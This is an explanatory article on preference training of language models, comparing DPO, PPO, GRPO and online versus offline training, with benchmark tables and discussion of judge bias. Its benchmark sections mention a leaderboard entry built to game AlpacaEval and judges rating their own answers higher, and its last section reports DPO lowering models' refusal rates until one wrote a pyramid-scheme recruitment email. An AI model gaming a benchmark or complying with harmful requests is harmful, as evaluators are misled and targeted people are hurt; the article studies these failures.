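The ratings of 7 December imply that Tülu 2 70B should win 49% of its comparisons with the June version of GPT-3.5 and 43% of those with the June version of GPT-4. Its 2,922 votes, which imply a margin of error of roughly 13 rating points either way, were too few votes to distinguish it from either version of GPT-3.5, so in this sense it was level with ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was much further ahead, with a rating of 1217.

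Vicuna was only 12 points behind Tülu 2, with less than half the parameters and no preference training. LMSYS did not list the SFT version of Tülu 2, so we can't tell from its ratings how much of the parity with ChatGPT came from DPO. Much of it may have come from the 70-billion-parameter base model and the ChatGPT conversations in the SFT data.

Zephyr became famous for beating Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, but it was 24 points behind that model in the Arena. Each model had more than 8,000 votes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Voters preferred Meta's model by about 53 to 47, despite its reputation for refusing too much.

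Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct did best among the open models. The French company Mistral AI trained it with SFT and then DPO (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Lambert had written only weeks earlier that he knew of no commercial model trained with DPO, so Mistral's use of the method was an important endorsement. Each layer of Mixtral has eight blocks of parameters, and a small network called a router picks two of them for every token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time.

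Mistral AI reported that Mixtral outperformed GPT-3.5 in the Arena, but its four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of comparisons. The company released the weights but not the training recipe. Jiang and colleagues describe the preference data only as a "paired feedback dataset" and give no scores for the model before DPO. Mixtral is therefore good evidence that a commercial developer found DPO worth using, but these omissions make it hard to tell how much DPO contributed to the model's performance.

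The votes are also imperfect because people can favor a confident style, as they did in the Berkeley imitation study. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site's votes agree well with those of expert raters, but experts can also reward a pleasant style. Visitors chose their own questions, from role-play to programming advice, so the ratings mostly measure how satisfying a model was in ordinary conversation.

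### Why GPT-4's verdicts were too generous

Tülu 2 70B scored almost four points higher than GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, although Arena visitors clearly preferred GPT-4. The AlpacaEval judge was the same June version of GPT-4. The discrepancy may be partly because GPT-4 had also labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, so DPO had trained Tülu 2 to write answers that GPT-4 would rate highly. Ivison and colleagues warned that this could inflate the scores, and Lambert calls it a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* includes a similar caution about models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs.

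In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three models judge the same answers, which gives an idea of how far judges favour their own. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's, whereas GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a higher win rate than the other judges did, so only part of the difference is self-preference. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order. This suggests that the bias is usually smaller than the differences between models, but the experiment did not measure the advantage a model gains from training on the judge's own preference labels.

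The bias towards long answers is easier to measure. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, changing only an instruction about length. Its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A fair test of ability should have given about 50% both times.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's past decisions:

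$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\big(d/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, $\theta$, is the model's general strength compared with the baseline. In the second, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the result. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 questions.

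With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, so most of the effect disappeared. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The correction changes the comparison with ChatGPT considerably. The scores below come from a July 2024 leaderboard preserved in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide to the benchmark by the software company Klu. They are much lower than the earlier scores because AlpacaEval had replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

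| Model | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 18.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 13.9% | 14.7% |

Before the correction, Tülu 2 was level with GPT-4, and Mixtral was ahead of both. After it, GPT-4 led Tülu 2 by nine points, and Tülu 2 fell between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. This ranking agrees much better with the human votes. But the judge is still a GPT-4 model, so the correction doesn't remove the advantage of training on GPT-4's preferences.

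DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers, but Zephyr's were almost twice as long. Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training fell furthest in the ranking after the correction for length. One was Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, whose win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Before the correction it was well ahead of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, and afterwards it was ten points behind.

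A third fault is that UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA questions, so Zephyr and Tülu 2 were both trained on part of the truthfulness test. Ivison and colleagues left the test out when they compared models trained on UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues had reported a score of 57.4 for Zephyr, well above Llama-2-Chat-70B's 44.9 but only about one point above the 56.3 of Mistral-Instruct, which shares Zephyr's base model. The contamination probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, since truthfulness also rose in Ai2's later experiment with the cleaned dataset, but we can't tell from the original scores how much of it was real.

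These benchmarks are of little use for ranking current models. GPT-4 Turbo already scored 9.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench in December 2023, which left little room for higher scores. According to Klu, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard has not changed since December 2024. Researchers designed its top entry, which has a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, to show how easily the benchmark can be gamed. Klu recommends human votes in the Arena, or the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, as better maintained alternatives.

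### Mathematics, code and reasoning

Tülu 2 matched ChatGPT only in chat. Lambert wrote in December 2023 that open models still had a lot of work to do to approach any OpenAI model in coding and reasoning. Ai2's own tests show where Tülu 2 fell short.

| Test | Tülu 2 70B before DPO | Tülu 2 70B after DPO | GPT-3.5 (March) | GPT-3.5 (June) | GPT-4 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 67.3 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 81.4 |
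| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 68.4 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 95.0 |
| Short Python programs | 68.5 | 68.9 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| TydiQA | 53.6 | 35.8 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| Average of the five | 66.2 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 83.5 |

The March version of GPT-3.5 was no better than Tülu 2 on MMLU and BBH, but it was slightly ahead in mathematics and almost 20 points ahead in code. Ivison and colleagues published an overall average that looks closer, 72.1 for Tülu 2 and 72.3 for the March version. That average also includes AlpacaEval and a toxicity test on which the March version did badly. On the five tests in the table, GPT-3.5 leads by eight points, about half of which Tülu 2 lost during DPO. (OpenAI may have trained its models on some of these tests, as Ivison and colleagues point out, so the true gaps could be smaller.)

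DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed performance on mathematics or code, and changing the base model had a much larger effect. Ai2 also ran SFT on Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had pretrained further on code. The resulting model, with only seven billion parameters and no DPO, solved 68.9% of the Python problems, as many as Tülu 2 70B. It was a much worse chat model, scoring 58.0% on AlpacaEval.

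Mixtral's results support the same conclusion. Before any chat training, it scored 60.7% on another set of Python problems, compared with 52.2% for GPT-3.5, and 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1%. (Mistral AI's GSM8K figure for GPT-3.5 is much lower than Ai2's because the two tested differently.) So by late 2023 an open model could match GPT-3.5 in these subjects, but it did so through pretraining. Ai2 later added a training stage for the models released with *Tulu 3* (2024), following SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

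### Starling and the DPO run that failed

Starling-7B came out the same month as Tülu 2, and its developers had tried DPO before switching to another method. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They trained a reward model on Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, and then improved the chat model with APA, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09, above every model at the time except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 88.5% to 92.0%.

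Lambert quotes the team's explanation of the choice. Their preliminary experiment with DPO brought no significant improvement over OpenChat 3.5, whereas several online methods worked about equally well once the team had found good settings. They suggest that another offline method may have had little to add because OpenChat's developers had already used a different kind of offline preference training. Online learning with a good reward model may also be more effective. They expected the best procedure to use an offline method such as DPO first and online reinforcement learning afterwards.

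Lambert doubted this and replied that DPO needed unusual settings, such as Zephyr's low learning rate, and perhaps special data like UltraFeedback. He made a similar objection to an Nvidia experiment in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO, because Nvidia had trained with DPO at a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times Zephyr's. He thought Zephyr and Tülu 2 had succeeded because of their data and a search for good settings, and that open teams needed data, tools and evaluations more than a better algorithm.

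His reply is reasonable, since DPO had disappointed people for months before Zephyr. It is also hard to refute, because one can blame almost any failed run on its settings. The passage from Starling's team gives neither a learning rate nor a β for the DPO experiment, so we can't tell from it whether they tested DPO fairly.

Starling's success is also less clear than its benchmark scores suggest. As with Zephyr, GPT-4 ranked the training data and then judged the results. In the Arena, Starling was rated 1083, and OpenChat 3.5, the model it started from, was rated 1077. That gap amounts to winning 51% of the votes, well within the margin of error. Starling was also 22 points behind Tülu 2 70B despite its higher MT-Bench score, which is unsurprising for a model with a tenth of the parameters.

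Lambert concluded that there was too little evidence on both sides. Starling and Tülu 2 differed not only in algorithm but also in base model, size, SFT data and preference data. He called for more direct comparisons, with shared code and published settings, and expected clear answers to take at least another six months.

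## Experiments that compared DPO and PPO on the same data

In 2024, three groups of researchers ran the direct comparisons that Lambert wanted. They trained the same starting model with different methods, using the same preference labels wherever they could. PPO usually beat DPO trained on stored pairs, by a little in conversation and sometimes by a lot in code. Those experiments used Llama 2 and other models that are now out of date. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on newer models, and the results help explain PPO's advantage.

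### Dialogue, safety and code

OpenAI and Anthropic had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO, yet models trained with DPO often had the best scores on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was the better method or academic teams were running PPO badly.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and PPO on Anthropic's 170,000 public comparisons. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored the results. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 test questions. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its two judgments conflicted.

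| Method | OpenAssistant score | PPO's wins, ties and losses against it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 58, 29, 13 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 42, 28, 30 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 36, 36, 28 |
| PPO | 0.718 | – |

PPO's lead of 42 to 30 over DPO is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five if the two were equally good. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, so PPO is probably better. On the OpenAssistant score, iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

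The second task used SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. DPO's results depended much more than PPO's on the starting model. When both methods started from a Llama 2 model whose only SFT was on general instructions, the PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. Running SFT on the dataset's safe answers first, which is close to what the DPO paper recommends, raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Discarding the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it further, to 95.8%.

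Iterative DPO reached a 99.9% safety rate after four rounds, so training on fresh answers solved the safety problem, but the model was still unhelpful. It scored −2.96 on the dataset's helpfulness scale, compared with 1.69 for PPO. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with PPO on the filtered pairs, however, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and it often refused to answer.

The programming tasks needed no human labels, because a computer can run each program against a set of tests. The score on APPS, a collection of programming problems, is the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passes. PPO got a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. There were no existing preference pairs, so the researchers used only iterative DPO and labeled programs as chosen or rejected based on their test results.

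CodeContests is harder. The model writes 1,000 programs per problem. Most fail the examples in the problem statement and are discarded, and ten of the rest are run on the hidden tests. The table gives the results for Code Llama 34B.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
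| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO's CodeContests score was a record at the time, ahead of the 16.4% of AlphaCode, a larger model built for such contests. DPO scored zero because its training run broke down, and after one epoch the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to DPO's tendency to favour answers outside the stored preference pairs, which they illustrate with a small three-answer example.

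In the CodeContests comparison, plain DPO and PPO used somewhat different data. DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO trained it on programs it had generated itself, using test results to show whether each one worked. PPO therefore gave the model far more information about its own mistakes. Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison with PPO because it also used test results on the model's own programs, but the model still performed worse than it had after SFT. PPO's gains depended on model size, however. With the seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% on the introductory problems, slightly below SFT's 30.0%.

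### The value of PPO know-how

Xu and colleagues also measured how much PPO's success depended on its settings by starting with a plain version and adding three adjustments one at a time. The CodeContests column shows the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is a looser measure than the one used before.

| Version | Dialogue (OpenAssistant score) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
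|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Plain PPO cut the score on introductory APPS problems by more than half. From this result alone, a team would have concluded that PPO makes coding models much worse, just as people who tested the trlX model in 2023 might have concluded that it makes chat models much worse.

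The first adjustment, advantage normalisation, brought most of the recovery. An answer's advantage is how much better or worse it did than the value function predicted. Normalisation shifts and rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard size, so the updates don't swing with the scale of the rewards. Larger batches, of 512 answers by default, average out more of the noise. With the third adjustment, the reference model slowly follows the policy instead of staying frozen, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

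The third change also means that the best PPO run no longer optimised the exact objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, because the reference model in that objective is fixed. Some of PPO's final lead may come from being able to move further from its starting model. This cannot explain most of the lead, because PPO was already well ahead of iterative DPO on the harder APPS problems without this change.

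All three were already known. The first two are common in other areas of reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues credit the third to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. But a team new to the field would still have had to discover that they mattered here, and each test required another expensive training run.

In dialogue, by contrast, plain PPO scored 0.706, already above both kinds of DPO, and all three adjustments together added only 0.012. Not knowing these adjustments could therefore matter greatly for code but hardly at all for the chat models that most open teams were trying to build.

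### One model and five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison in the same study where they tested DPO on 14 preference datasets. They took five of the datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and trained Tülu 2 13B on each with both DPO and PPO. For PPO, they first fitted a 13-billion-parameter reward model to the same pairs. They then had the policy generate new answers to prompts from the same dataset during training, without adding any preference labels.

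PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets. The gap ranged from 0.1 points on Anthropic's data to 1.2 points on UltraFeedback. The table shows scores averaged over the five datasets.

| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
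| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Average | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

The overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of changing the dataset. It may also be not much larger than the variation between runs. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison and 61.7 for the same set-up in another experiment.

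PPO's biggest advantage over DPO was 2.9 points in coding, partly because DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points on average, while PPO raised it slightly. When DPO trained on Nectar, the score fell by six points. The safety gap comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena votes. Training on them made the model less safe with both methods, but the safety score fell to 67.3 with DPO and only to 79.4 with PPO.

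DPO's 2.5-point lead in truthfulness is just as uneven across datasets. DPO scored eight points higher than PPO on Nectar but 2.2 points lower on UltraFeedback, where PPO led in five of the six categories and trailed by 0.1 in the other.

PPO models were much more likely than DPO models to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, even without examples of how to do so. This may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

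A separate reward model also gives PPO options that DPO lacks. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, which raised the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%. When they also took the training prompts from GSM8K's training set, the score reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT. Ordinary DPO cannot use those prompts, because they have no pairs of labelled answers. But the larger reward model made little difference on other tests, and the overall average rose by only 0.6 points.

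The researchers repeated part of the work on Llama 3 8B, a newer base model. The average was 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO, 64.9 after PPO with an eight-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with the 70-billion one. (A sentence in the paper has DPO beating PPO here, but the results table shows the opposite.)

Then they added more mathematics and coding prompts to the best of these PPO runs, and its average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, though the new prompts should have raised it. The same change had lowered the older Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. A change that looked harmless could make a PPO run fail, even for an experienced team with working code.

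Such failures waste a lot of time because the runs are long. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO. With PPO it took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, roughly nine times as long in total.

### Online and offline training with one loss

PPO uses a different algorithm from DPO, and it also learns online, from answers the model generates during training. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

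Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this at Google DeepMind. They left PPO out and used a close relative of DPO, called IPO, for both online and offline training. Its loss on a pair is

$$\big(\Delta_\theta(y_c)-\Delta_\theta(y_r)-m\big)^2$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss and $m$ is a fixed target. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two log-ratios, whereas IPO aims for a gap of a particular size.

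To stand in for human judgment, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model that neither method could query during training. They used it to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline training used those labelled pairs directly. For online training, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, and this model labelled two new answers from the policy at each step. The large model then judged the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

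These experiments compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, as the DPO paper's film-review experiment did. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Both methods got worse when the policy moved too far from the SFT model, as happens when policies exploit flaws in a learned reward.

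Online training won even though its fresh answers added no new information about what the judge wanted. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
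| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Measure each policy's accuracy on the stored pairs | Offline policies were more accurate but wrote worse answers |
| The contrast between chosen and rejected answers causes the trouble | Use plain SFT on the preferred answers instead | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The models are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

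In the most revealing test, a policy was trained offline on pairs saved from an online run, shuffled to different degrees. With the pairs in their original order, offline training repeats the online run exactly, because the policy trains on the same data at the same points. A little shuffling did no harm, but a thorough shuffle removed most of the benefit even though the pairs were the same. The benefit came from training on answers close to the ones the policy would write at that point in training.

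This also explains why excellent answers were poor training data. When both answers in a pair came from the finished online policy, the SFT model was trained on the difference between two answers it would rarely write. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Zephyr's UltraFeedback pairs did not meet that condition because other models had written them.

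The experiment used small models and a neural network in place of human raters, so the gap may be a different size for a modern assistant. But the experiment shows that an online method can have an advantage without PPO's specific components.

PPO itself performs slightly worse when it trains on answers from an earlier version of the policy. Generating answers took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, so they tried generating 512 at a time instead of 64 and then training on them in eight portions. By the last portion, the policy had already changed since it generated the answers. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

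### Giving DPO fresh answers

If fresh answers matter more than the algorithm, DPO should catch up when trained on them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by comparing DPO with GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GRPO is a relative of PPO that needs no value function, and it had by then become the usual choice for training reasoning models.

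The experiments varied one number, $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers. In fully online DPO, $s$ is 1, so the latest model writes every batch. Values in between give semi-online DPO. Because the offline version also trained on the model's own answers rather than other models' text, any remaining gap between it and the online version comes from using answers written by an outdated model.

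The first task used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with two judges, and scores on Arena-Hard, a tougher chat benchmark.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge |
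|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 21.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, $s$ = 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO, $s$ = 1 | 75.2% | 55.0% | 59.1 |

Offline DPO did far worse than GRPO, while every version of DPO that used fresh answers did about as well as GRPO or better. The highest win rates are doubtful, since an eight-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be that much better than GPT-4 Turbo, and the second judge gave much lower scores. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, GRPO came first, with 54.3 against 50.4 for online DPO. But both judges put offline DPO well below the rest on both benchmarks.

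The results on mathematics were similar, and the measure was more objective. A program checked the final answers, and each DPO training pair consisted of a correct solution and an incorrect one. On Math500, a set of competition problems, the starting model solved 47.4% and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. The semi-online and online versions of DPO and GRPO all scored between 57% and 59%, with standard errors of just over one point. Even a version that refreshed the model only once every 100 updates scored 58.9%.

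That last result matters in practice because a team that refreshes its model every 100 updates can generate a large batch of answers in parallel, on separate machines if necessary. This avoids constantly switching between generating answers and updating the model, which slows online training. The team still needs a reward model or an automatic checker, so it loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive in 2023.

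These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO used fresh programs and accurate labels and still made the model worse at coding. The difference may come from how the two experiments handled problems the model failed to solve. Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer when none of the model's five programs worked, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the model had no correct solution. Such failures are common on hard programming problems, so many of the chosen answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment would have been unlike anything the model wrote. Nobody has tested this explanation by rerunning their experiment without the dataset's solutions.

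A small biology experiment supports the same conclusion. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to improve a model's predictions of one protein's shape, with a limited number of calls to a compute-intensive scoring program. With 100 calls, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed at 0.55 to 0.57 however many calls were used to label its stale samples.

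*Humanline* (2025) describes the opposite combination, an offline version of GRPO that treats the chosen and rejected answers in a stored pair as its group of samples. The choice between DPO and its rivals is therefore separate from the choice between stored and fresh answers, although people often treated them as one in the early debate.

### Research agents and the price of fresh samples

A model can generate fresh answers quickly and cheaply when it only has to write a paragraph. Research agents need much more time and money because they search the web and read pages over many steps before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. Fifty updates required about $350 of web searches, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 data-centre chips.

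They built their final agent, OffSeeker, without online training. They first trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on 33,000 records of successful research. This model then attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for a single round of DPO. The pairs were offline data, but they came from the model that DPO would train, the kind of stored data that Tang and colleagues found most useful.

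DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, its score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. OffSeeker also matched or beat several agents of around 30 billion parameters that had been trained online. Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that a strong research agent doesn't require expensive online reinforcement learning.

The OffSeeker results don't show that DPO is as good as online training, because the agents compared had different training data and base models. The results table omits the paper's own GRPO run, which would have been the closest match. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker but was trained online, beat it on three of the six benchmarks. On one of these, a Chinese web-search test called BrowseComp-zh, WebExplorer-8B scored 31.8% and OffSeeker scored 26.6%.

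Other teams' results also leave it unclear how much online training adds. It raised the BrowseComp-zh score of the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2 from 28.3% to 44.1%, a much larger gain than the 2.4 points that OffSeeker got from DPO. But the nine-billion-parameter DeepDive scored slightly lower with online training, falling from 15.7% to 15.1%.

The claim that OffSeeker's training cost nothing in searches also depends on excluding the searches used to collect the research records. A sample of the tasks took about 11 tool calls each, so 33,000 records would need about 370,000 calls. If all of them were searches, they would cost about $370 at the price Zhou and colleagues assume, roughly the same as their GRPO test. Later teams can avoid this cost because the records and pairs are free to download.

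### Did each side tune its own method harder?

Rafailov and colleagues had an obvious interest in DPO, and they compared it with weak PPO baselines. Later comparisons may have been unfair to DPO instead. Lambert had already complained that Nvidia tested DPO at far too high a learning rate, and a similar complaint applies to Xu and colleagues. They made three special adjustments to PPO, trained it on code for up to 16 epochs, and kept the version with the best validation score. They trained DPO on code for one epoch because its results were getting worse. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but report only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, which is twice the rate that worked for Zephyr.

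Varying $\beta$ made little difference to DPO, whose dialogue score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for values from 0.05 to 0.2. PPO was more sensitive. Its score dropped from 0.718 to 0.629 at $\beta$ = 0.2, which would have erased most of its lead. A lower learning rate might have prevented DPO's failure on CodeContests, so its score of zero there is poor evidence about what a well-run DPO can do.

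The objection applies less to Ivison and colleagues. For DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates, the highest a hundred times the lowest, and chose the rate Zephyr used. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty and varied the batch size and number of epochs. The same group was known for a DPO model, so it had little reason to favour PPO. With this more even treatment, PPO's lead shrank to 0.7 points.

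Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline method but kept the online method at one setting. That setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it carefully for summaries. Nobody had tuned it for the other three datasets, and online training still did better on them. Uneven tuning therefore cannot easily explain the advantage of training on fresh answers.

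In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared eight methods in one codebase with the same settings, training small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method based on GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. But two other GRPO variants scored only 39.6% and 5.2% after one epoch, so learning from fresh answers did not guarantee good results. At half a billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than the best online method, 34.0% to 32.5%.

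Identical settings are not entirely fair either, since a learning rate that suits one loss may be wrong for another. The benchmark also partly measured whether a model formatted its answer as expected. The untrained three-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when other formats counted. On the harder MATH problems, the nine-point gap between online training and DPO disappeared, and five methods finished within 0.54 points of one another.

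Li also compared the original DPO loss with 19 variants from three years of work on the formula, training each one five times. In this test, none of the variants was significantly better than the original, and one was significantly worse.

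## How a falling DPO loss can leave a model worse

DPO can weaken the behaviour that its training pairs reward, even as its loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2B-IT. They wanted the models to refuse more often and did not try to keep them helpful. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

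Training used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

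One prompt was a request for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Of Llama's two answers, the chosen one began "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme", and the rejected one began "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". After DPO, the model wrote the email. Bad labels can't explain this, since no pair had a harmful answer ranked above a refusal.

### One loss, two very different policies

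The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's. The table adds a second policy to the earlier worked example, where β is 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Changes from the reference | Scaled margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | – | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −38 | −44 | +2 and −6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
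| Policy B | −43 | −49 | −3 and −11 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

Policies A and B have the same loss, but A makes the chosen answer more likely than it was, while B makes it about twenty times less likely (e³ ≈ 20). B widens the gap only because the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. In the refusal experiment, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 48.1 for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers.

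### Where the lost probability goes

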